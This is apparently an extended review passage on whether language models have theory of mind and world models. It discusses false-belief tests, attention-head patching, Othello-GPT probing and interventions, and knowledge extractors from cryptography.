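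Ullman had assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Adults and models were both nearly perfect on the standard stories and on new ones with the same structure. GPT models again did badly on the altered versions, but the 757 people who tried them also failed on half of the alterations. A wrong answer to an altered story therefore cannot show, by itself, that whoever gave it lacks theory of mind, although these results do not show that the models are as capable as people.

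Success is just as hard to interpret. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested nested beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at six levels of nesting, which might mean that it has an excellent theory of mind or that it uses a method quite unlike the human one.

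### Controls from research on animals and infants

Psychologists met this problem with Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans could perform without his trainer, which made fraud unlikely, and official investigators declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans gave wrong answers when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been using small, involuntary changes in people's expressions to decide when to stop tapping.

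Pfungst's controls worked because they separated two explanations that usually predict the same behaviour. Kosinski's true-belief stories similarly help distinguish whether a model is tracking Sam's belief or just assuming that characters in such stories are wrong.

Even careful controls can miss something. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research needs more of this kind of argument, in which researchers design experiments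 to try to disprove their own hypotheses as well as other people's.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, reply to Kosinski with Morgan's canon, a rule from early animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one will do. They concede that the rule may lack justification, but warn against overlooking simple associative learning. They suspect that developers trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. Changing the names and objects in the tasks would not reveal such training, so they call for tasks with a radically different structure. They also predict that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when a container is transparent. GPT-4's errors fit that prediction, although training on ordinary text with many false-belief stories could have had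 the same effect.

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test may have construct validity for children but not for machines. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a red mark on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be valid for children. Similarly, someone who doubts that GPT-4 has theory of mind, even though it passes the false-belief task, can still accept the task as a valid test for children.

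Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to the fact that "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the same answers as people or reaching them by the same computation. Most of the evidence that models give the same answers comes from standard tests. Critics use altered stories to argue that models do not use the same computation, but these stories provide only indirect evidence about how a model reaches its answers.

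### How much language statistics explain

People's own answers to false-belief stories may depend a good deal on patterns in language. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to test this. If a language model's probabilities fully explain how people answer, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. If what the character saw still affects people's answers after researchers control for those probabilities, people must also be using something else.

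Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, applied this reasoning to 41 open models and 613 people. They used 192 short passages in which someone moved an object while a character was either present or absent, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new locations. The character's presence reliably shifted these probabilities in 14 of the models, always in the right direction. The models averaged 56.4% correct, not much better than guessing. The best model was right on 74.5% of the passages, and people were right on 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of the character's presence on people's answers.

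Language statistics better explained a subtler effect. Both people and models tended to choose the old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims, and a model can learn this from text. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

Language statistics may therefore account for part of human performance. Whether people need anything more is less certain, because the answer depends on which models researchers use to estimate what can be learned from language. The largest models in the main sample had about 32 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial systems because their makers disclose too little about how they train them. "Language statistics" also describes only what a model learned from, and a network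 that learned from text alone could still compute what John saw when it processes a story.

### Two groups of attention heads

Sahin and colleagues looked for that computation inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wanted to know whether the model answers false-belief questions using a mechanism specific to beliefs, memorised story patterns or a more general procedure. They studied its attention heads, which carry information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. The model has 40 heads in each of its 48 layers, 1,920 in total.

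The method relies on paired prompts. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice would look for it on Elm Avenue because her belief is out of date. In the other story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. She would again go to Elm Avenue, but this time her belief is up to date. The stories differ in what Sahin and colleagues call divergence, meaning whether a representation, such as Alice's belief, no longer matches the world.

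They then patched one head at a time. They ran the model on the first story, saved the head's output at the last token of the prompt, and substituted it for the same head's output during a run on the second story. If the head carries the answer "Elm Avenue", the patch should make no difference, since both stories have that answer. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the patch should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in the second story. That answer is wrong in both stories, so the model cannot simply have copied it from the first.

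A single head may only nudge the model towards another answer, so the researchers measured the size of the nudge. Before computing probabilities, a language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The mediation score is

(logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer, with the patch) − (the same difference without the patch).

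Suppose that without the patch "Juniper" has a logit of 7 and "Elm" has 12, a difference of −5. If the patch changes the logits to 9 and 10, the difference rises by 4 to −1, so the score is 4. A positive score means the patch moved the model towards the predicted answer.

In other pairs, Alice's belief had the same status in both stories but the correct answer changed. Comparing these stories identified heads that help to retrieve the answer, and they were mostly different from the divergence heads. The main divergence heads were in layers 29 to 35 and the main retrieval heads in layers 36 to 46, with only five heads in both groups. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores correlated at just 0.21.

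Sahin and colleagues also made pairs in which both divergence and the answer changed. If the model combines two separate steps, a head's score on these pairs should be roughly the sum of its scores on the other two kinds. The correlation with the sum was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the retrieval scores alone. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with the sum was 0.99.

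### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

To test whether the divergence heads are specific to minds, the researchers replaced Alice with a photograph. A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, Bob moves the truck, and the researchers ask the model where the photograph shows it. They also wrote short Python programs. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so if `a` changes later, `b` stays as it was, like Alice's outdated belief. The instruction `b = a` only gives the list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`.

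Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The divergence scores correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

Heads with similar scores could still carry different signals, so Sahin and colleagues tried transferring the signal between tasks. For 22 divergence heads, they calculated the average difference in output between up-to-date and outdated cases. They scaled this difference to suit the new task, added it to the heads' outputs on other prompts, and measured how far the model moved towards the opposite answer. They then subtracted the effect of a random change of the same size, since any change might disturb the model.

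On belief prompts, the signal from belief stories shifted the balance between the two answers by 20.9 logits, the signal from photographs by 23.2, and the signal from code by 15.6. Each one-logit shift multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so these effects are very large. Reversing the signal reversed the shift, and shuffling the signal among the heads almost removed the shift. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal.

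| Source of the signal | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The weaker transfers suggest that the three tasks share an important component but not a whole mechanism.

In the stories, an outdated belief always matched the first location mentioned, so the heads might have been signalling "first location" rather than divergence. The researchers could vary the two separately in Python. There, the heads' outputs tracked whether a list was a copy much more closely than its position, and patching still worked when the answer was in the same position in both programs. This is fairly strong evidence that the heads signal divergence in code, but only indirect evidence that they do so in the stories.

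Finally, the researchers changed the divergence signal just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Adding the signal for an outdated belief made the retrieval heads put more weight on the old location, and subtracting it made them favour the current one. The answers were harder to change, as the model named the old location on 31% of true-belief prompts when the signal was added and the current location on only 5% of false-belief prompts when it was subtracted. The signal evidently helps to direct retrieval, but other information must also affect the answer.

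### Does a general mechanism rule out theory of mind?

Neuroscientists have made the same comparison between beliefs and photographs in people, with a different result. According to Sahin and colleagues' summary of the research, a region towards the back of the brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also varies with what another person believes, but not with whether the belief is true. Researchers usually take this to mean that people have brain machinery specifically for thinking about minds, though some dispute this. The heads in Qwen show nearly the opposite pattern, responding much more to whether a representation is out of date than to whether it belongs to a mind.

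The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Imaging researchers compare the response to beliefs with the response to photographs, which cancels out whatever the two have in common. If the human brain has a general divergence detector, this comparison would hide it. Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share, so they could have missed something that only beliefs involve.

They also patched only the last token of the prompt. By then the model may already have worked out that Alice was away when Bob moved the truck, a step that a line of Python doesn't require. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found evidence that models use what a character saw. When a model had to infer a belief from what the character had seen, changing whom the character saw act changed the answer in 99% of cases. When the story stated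 the belief outright, such changes had almost no effect. Steele and colleagues also found a general-purpose component: the same small part of the activations held a colour whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality. Separate components selected which of the two the model reported. These components may not be specific to reasoning about minds either, since Steele and colleagues report that models handle fiction and counterfactuals in a similar format.

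Concluding from a general mechanism that Qwen has no theory of mind also requires a view about what theory of mind is. The mechanism is irrelevant if theory of mind only means giving the answers that people give. If it means using the same computation as people, the result counts against Qwen, provided that the usual interpretation of the brain data is correct. But it is hard to see why theory of mind should in itself require specialised machinery. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill with the same arithmetic they use for everything else still knows what they owe. Similarly, a system might work out what Alice believes by keeping track of which information is out of date. Dismissing this only because people do it differently would be the anthropocentric bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

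The result does support a narrower doubt, because a mechanism for detecting outdated information should help with theory-of-mind tasks that depend on it, but there is no reason to expect it to help with working out what somebody wants. Sahin and colleagues say that they have not established whether the models reason about minds, or ruled out circuits specific to belief. Their stories used three templates with two possible answers, so a very abstract memorised pattern could still be enough to answer correctly. They also have not tested the heads on stories like those GPT-4o got wrong, or on characters who receive several pieces of news in turn. They suggest, among other tests, giving Alice and Bob different beliefs about the same object. A model could not work out whose belief to report from a signal that only marks information as out of date.

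## Does a network trained on Othello moves know the board?

A story about Alice and a food truck leaves most of its world undescribed, so nobody can list everything a model should represent after processing it. A board game is easier to study because the moves determine the whole position. Much of the argument about whether networks learn about the world behind their training data has therefore concerned a small network that receives only lists of Othello moves. In this section, a network counts as knowing the board if it has an internal state that matches the position and uses that state to choose moves. Researchers call such a state, together with whatever updates it, a world model.

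### A game without a board

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the middle. On each turn, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's own, and then turn the trapped discs over. One move can turn over several discs, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

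In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D6, and each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc had its own token. The input didn't include disc colours, the rules or which squares are neighbours. The network learned to predict the next move, so its training rewarded legal play rather than winning.

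After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02% on games it had never seen. Memorising whole games cannot explain this result, but the network might still have been using statistical patterns that have little to do with a board.

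### Reading the board from activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer of the network. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of its own, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. The best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% when applied to a network with random parameters.

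*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the objection that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from any activations that preserve the list of moves. The probe's failure to reconstruct the board from the random network's activations partly answers this objection, because those activations also preserve some information about the moves.

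In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% when the colours were labelled "black" and "white".

The change of labels matters because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot convert one coding into the other. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs, the labels a human spectator would use. Suppose the network instead stores +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and separately stores +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign, so finding its colour requires multiplying them, which a linear probe cannot do. Relative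 coding also suits the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours".

Even a high score needs a comparison, because some of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier could predict the board from who placed each disc and when, without computing which discs had flipped. In the black-and-white coding, the classifier got 80% of squares right and Garg's linear probe got 74.5%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. In the relative coding, the classifier scored 81% and the linear probe 98.6%. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect one, which is good evidence that the effects of flips are in the activations.

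### Changing one disc

Even a perfect probe would not settle whether the network uses the board to choose its moves. The network might compute the board as a by-product that no later layer reads, and choose its moves in some other way. Similarly, a listener can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, even though the noise does not drive the car.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations. If the probe classified the disc on E6 as white, for example, they calculated how small changes to the activations would affect the probe's output, and adjusted them step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. They made this change at the most recent move, starting in a middle layer, and repeated it in every layer after that. They had to repeat it because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflected the original board. In one example,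 when they changed a disc in only one layer, the next layer changed it back.

If the network uses the board to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal for the altered board. To score them, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of the network's top predictions, and added up the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they scored the network's original predictions against the same board. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have learned the right answers for them from examples. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

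Nanda and colleagues did the same with much simpler arithmetic. Their linear probe provides a direction in the space of activations for each state of each square. To change a square, they added that direction to the activations:

*x*′ = *x* + *α* *p*<sub>*d*</sub>

Here *x* is the list of activations, *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and *α* sets the size of the change. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction. The results were as good as those from the more elaborate method:

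| Change to the board | No intervention | Nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These experiments largely answer the worry that the board state is a by-product the network doesn't use. If later layers did not use the state, changing it should not have produced the right new set of legal moves, especially for impossible positions. The network represents the board by the standard that Millière and Buckner describe, because the state carries information about the board and the network uses that information. The experiments also make the state misrepresent the position, and the moves change to match the error.

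The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the interventions show that the network acquired a representation that plays a role in its predictions. The paper accepts that Ng is right about Othello if "understanding" means only that, but argues that any richer kind of understanding would need separate evidence.

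### Moves that come before the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by finding the earliest layer in which the probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest in which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they required only the squares that made each move legal to be correct.

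Late in the game, the network may be relying on cruder information than the full board, because few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But changing a disc in the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions to match in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and improves it later using the board. The interventions show that the represented board contributes to the predictions, but not that every prediction depends on it.

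### Do equal boards get equal treatment?

Computer scientists who doubt that such networks learn world models have mostly tested behaviour. In 2024 a team led by Keyon Vafa at Harvard used a criterion from automata theory, the study of abstract machines that change state as they receive symbols. Under this criterion, two sequences lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Players can reach the same Othello position through different orders of moves, so a network that tracks the board should allow the same next moves after each order.

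According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a network trained on random games treated identical boards alike, but one trained on championship games did not. The second network would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games.

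This counts less against the Othello-GPT that most people discuss than against another network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games. That network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and its best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. Strong players also avoid many legal moves, so a network can predict their games well without learning everything the rules allow.

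### Learning a new task from a few examples

The team's next test, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how a trained network handles a new task when it has only a few examples. The examples never determine the answer in every new case, so the network must extrapolate. Its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others is its inductive bias. If it has learned to represent Othello games as board positions, its answers on a new task should depend on the position and not on the order of the moves that led to it.

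To measure this, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 datasets, each with new random labels, and compared the network's predictions for other sequences. Write *φ*(*x*) for the board that sequence *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) for the fine-tuned network's prediction. The two measures, averaged over datasets and pairs of sequences, are:

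Respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′))

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′))

A network respects state if it gives the same answer to sequences that lead to the same board. It distinguishes state if it does not consistently give the same answer to sequences that lead to different boards.

Take four sequences, where *a* and *b* lead to board A while *c* and *d* lead to board B. There are four ways to label two boards, and an imaginary network might make these predictions after fine-tuning on each:

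| Labels | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of sequences with the same board, *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*. These match in six of the eight comparisons, so the network scores 0.75 for respecting state. Each row also has four pairs with different boards. These match in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so the network scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for distinguishing state. A network that followed the boards perfectly would score 1 for respecting state and 0.5 for distinguishing it, because two random labels are the same half the time. A network that always output 0 would score 1 and 0, which is why the test needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

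Two randomly chosen openings that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass the test just by comparing which squares appear in each. Vafa and colleagues also ruled out this shortcut by building the test from openings that were all reorderings of one another.

### The Othello results

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, the design behind Othello-GPT and most language models, and four designs that process a sequence one step at a time. After training on Othello games, all five gave a legal move as their top prediction more than 99% of the time. The table compares networks that had this training with networks that started the new tasks from random parameters. The last column comes from a separate task, judging whether Black or White has more discs.

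| Network | Respecting state, untrained → trained | Distinguishing state, untrained → trained | Accuracy on which colour has more discs, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

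Learning to play legal Othello did not improve the transformer's score for respecting state, and it lowered its score for distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks do not use the board as a basis for new tasks.

They also looked for what the networks use instead. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing different boards that have the same legal moves, and 0.63 at distinguishing boards whose legal moves differ. All five networks showed this pattern, so they seem to group positions partly by which moves are legal. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often had some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues connect this with a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb. But such rules can still produce an accurate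 board, so the 2024 finding alone doesn't refute Li and colleagues.

The scores for distinguishing state are hard to interpret. An untrained RNN, which had learned nothing about Othello, got 0.99. A good player who had seen a few labelled boards might also reasonably guess that two boards differing in one disc have the same label, and this would lower the score. The scores for respecting state are a bigger problem for the claim that the transformer has a general-purpose representation of the board, since a network that relied only on that representation would have to give the same answer whenever the board was the same.

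The last column of the table suggests the opposite. Counting discs requires information about the board, and training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%, so predicting moves taught it something that also helps it count discs. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with a stronger bias towards the board did better on three tasks of this kind, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Their published scores imply that the correlations with accuracy are negative, reaching −0.96 for a task about discs on the edge of the board. The untrained RNN's extreme score accounts for much of that figure, but the correlation is still negative without it. These data therefore don't support the claim that their measures predict success on new board tasks.

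### Planets without gravity

In the best-known experiment from the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, which it did almost perfectly. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose outputs depended on this state, it often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

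They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different and meaningless formulas, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The task was feasible, because the search found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple comparison method that received the true state.

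Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of this failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. A network has to learn which tokens stand for neighbouring places, and this one had learned it only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

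Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to make the networks more robust. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With two, a linear probe could decode the gravitational force almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100, the probe decoded the force less accurately, at about 0.9, but could recover the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit at 0.998. The network given 100 positions apparently fits an ellipse and continues along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. It also predicted more accurately over long periods.

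A network that fails a test for Newton's world model may have a different one that suits its task better. Liu and colleagues' evidence for this comes from probes, so it is weaker than the evidence from interventions on Othello-GPT.

### Later evidence on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue without relying on probes that networks trained on Othello moves learn a model of the board. They trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and looked for a mapping that aligned one model's activations with another's. They found that the models had learned very similar features, and report matching them with up to 99% accuracy without paired training examples. They also plotted how the models represent moves and found the spatial layout of the board.

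Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It shows that the result is not limited to one small network. But models trained on the same games could resemble one another because they learned the same move statistics, and similarity does not show what information a model uses. The models also had trouble planning ahead. After training on all the random games, they made illegal single moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to 3% to 6% when they had to generate two moves in a row. With championship games, the two-move error rate was 22% to 37%.

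A world model should also include how the board changes. Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far Othello-GPT's activations shifted from one move to the next. When they compared a random illegal move with a random legal one, the illegal move scored higher on this measure 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 76% for illegal moves that trapped no discs. Separate linear probes could also tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. The network's activations therefore carry information about the rules as well as the position, but Cao and colleagues leave for future work whether changing that information would change the network's moves.

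### One task or many

Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) observes that researchers who study the insides of networks increasingly use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in that sense. Vafa and colleagues require a network that builds on the state when it learns something new. Theorems about inferring world models from an agent's capabilities are closer to their requirement, because they concern success at many goals, and Othello-GPT has only one.

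Both sets of results can be right. Li's and Nanda's groups changed the network's representation of the board and saw the next move change, so they tested whether the network uses the board for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether it relies on the board more than on anything else in its activations when a new task could be learned in several ways. Those activations also contain the order of the moves and the list of legal replies, and fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels could easily pick up either. The representation of the board may even weaken before the network produces its output, since the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe rose from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth.

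The network might therefore know the board well enough to play legally, yet use that knowledge poorly in other tasks. A representationalist can explain this easily, because a state can guide one activity without being available to all of them. A dispositionalist would be more reluctant to say that the network knows the board, because a person who could always name a legal move but could not reliably recognise the same position twice would be an odd example of someone who knows where the pieces are.

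The results for counting discs suggest that fine-tuning can make the board available, but they don't show that the fine-tuned network uses the same internal board that it used to choose moves. To test this, researchers could fine-tune Othello-GPT to say which colour has more discs, choose a position where one disc decides the answer, and use Nanda and colleagues' method to change that disc in the network's internal board. If the answer changed, the network would be using the same board to count discs as to choose moves.

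## Can knowledge be proved from what a system can do?

The Othello experiments tested particular networks, and other networks might give different results. Computer scientists have also tried to prove theorems that hold for every system meeting certain conditions, whatever is inside it. Some tasks are impossible without certain information, so a system that succeeds at them must have that information. Cryptographers worked out the first precise version of this argument in the 1980s, to let people prove that they know a secret without revealing it.

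### Secrets and extractors

In cryptography, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called a knowledge extractor, can use the machine to compute the secret. The machine does not have to output the secret. The extractor may send the machine messages, read its replies and reset it to an earlier state.

Take a secret number *x* between 0 and 10. Everyone knows that 2<sup>*x*</sup> leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The answer is 7, since 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. With numbers this small, anyone can find it by trial and error, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which ordinary computers have no known method that is fast enough. A machine called the prover can show a verifier that it knows *x* in three messages:

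1. The prover picks a random number *r* from 0 to 10 and sends the remainder of 2<sup>*r*</sup> on division by 23. If *r* is 5, it sends 9.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge *c* from 0 to 10.
3. The prover sends *s*, the remainder of *r* + *cx* on division by 11.

The verifier accepts if 2<sup>*s*</sup> and 9 × 13<sup>*c*</sup> leave the same remainder on division by 23. If the challenge *c* is 1, then *r* + *cx* is 12, which the prover reduces modulo 11 to send *s* = 1, and both remainders are 2. The verifier learns nothing useful about *x*, because the random *r* hides it.

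Unlike the verifier, an extractor that has received the reply 1 can return the prover to the moment just after the first message and send the challenge 2 instead. The prover still has the same *r*, so *r* + *cx* is now 19 and it replies 8. Subtracting the first reply from the second removes *r* and leaves the secret, 8 − 1 = 7.

Such a scheme needs to be complete, meaning that a prover with the secret always convinces the verifier. Proof systems must normally also be sound, meaning that false statements rarely pass. Soundness isn't enough here, because it is true that a suitable *x* exists, whoever makes the claim. A proof of knowledge therefore has to meet a stronger condition:

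P(extractor obtains the secret) ≥ P(prover convinces the verifier) − *κ*

*κ* is the knowledge error, which allows for provers that pass by luck. In the example it is 1/11, the chance of guessing the challenge, because a cheat who guesses correctly can choose *s* first and work backwards to a suitable first message. A prover that passes more often than that must sometimes be able to answer two different challenges after the same first message, and those two answers are enough to compute *x*. Ten rounds in a row reduce a cheat's chance of passing them all to about one in 26 billion.

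Cryptographers took some time to settle on a good definition of a "proof of knowledge". Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested the idea in 1985, but in 1992 Bellare and Goldreich complained in *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge* that the commonly cited definitions were inadequate for some applications and kept misleading new researchers.

The extractor has to be efficient because, with unlimited time, anyone could compute the secret from the public numbers, so everyone would count as knowing it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues more generally that the time and memory a computation needs should matter to philosophers. One of his examples is logical omniscience, the problem that some theories of knowledge credit people with knowing everything that follows from what they know.

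The cryptographic definition resembles the philosophers' in requiring truth and in limiting luck. But it does not require the machine to believe anything.

### Choosing between two goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about agents in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals nearly as well as possible must contain a model of its environment, and they gave an algorithm that recovers this model from the agent's choices. The model consists of approximate transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. It contains more than the board that Li and colleagues decoded from Othello-GPT, which describes the current position but not how positions change.

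Imagine a robot whose environment has only two states, room A and room B, with a sticky door between them. When the robot pushes the door from A, it gets through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. Pushing from B always takes it back to A. The robot can also ring a bell or flash a light, neither of which moves it. A researcher who does not know the probability tells the robot to do one of two things:

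- ring the bell, then get through on at most *k* of its next ten pushes from A; or
- flash the light, then get through on more than *k* of them.

The robot's first action commits it to one goal, and after that it can only push and see what happens. To choose well, it has to pick the more likely outcome.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
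| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Flash |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Flash |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Flash |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Ring |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Ring |

A robot that always chooses well switches from flashing to ringing when *k* reaches 3. The researcher divides 3 by 10, the number of pushes, and estimates the probability at 0.3. The switch alone is consistent with any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, and a longer series of pushes would narrow the range.

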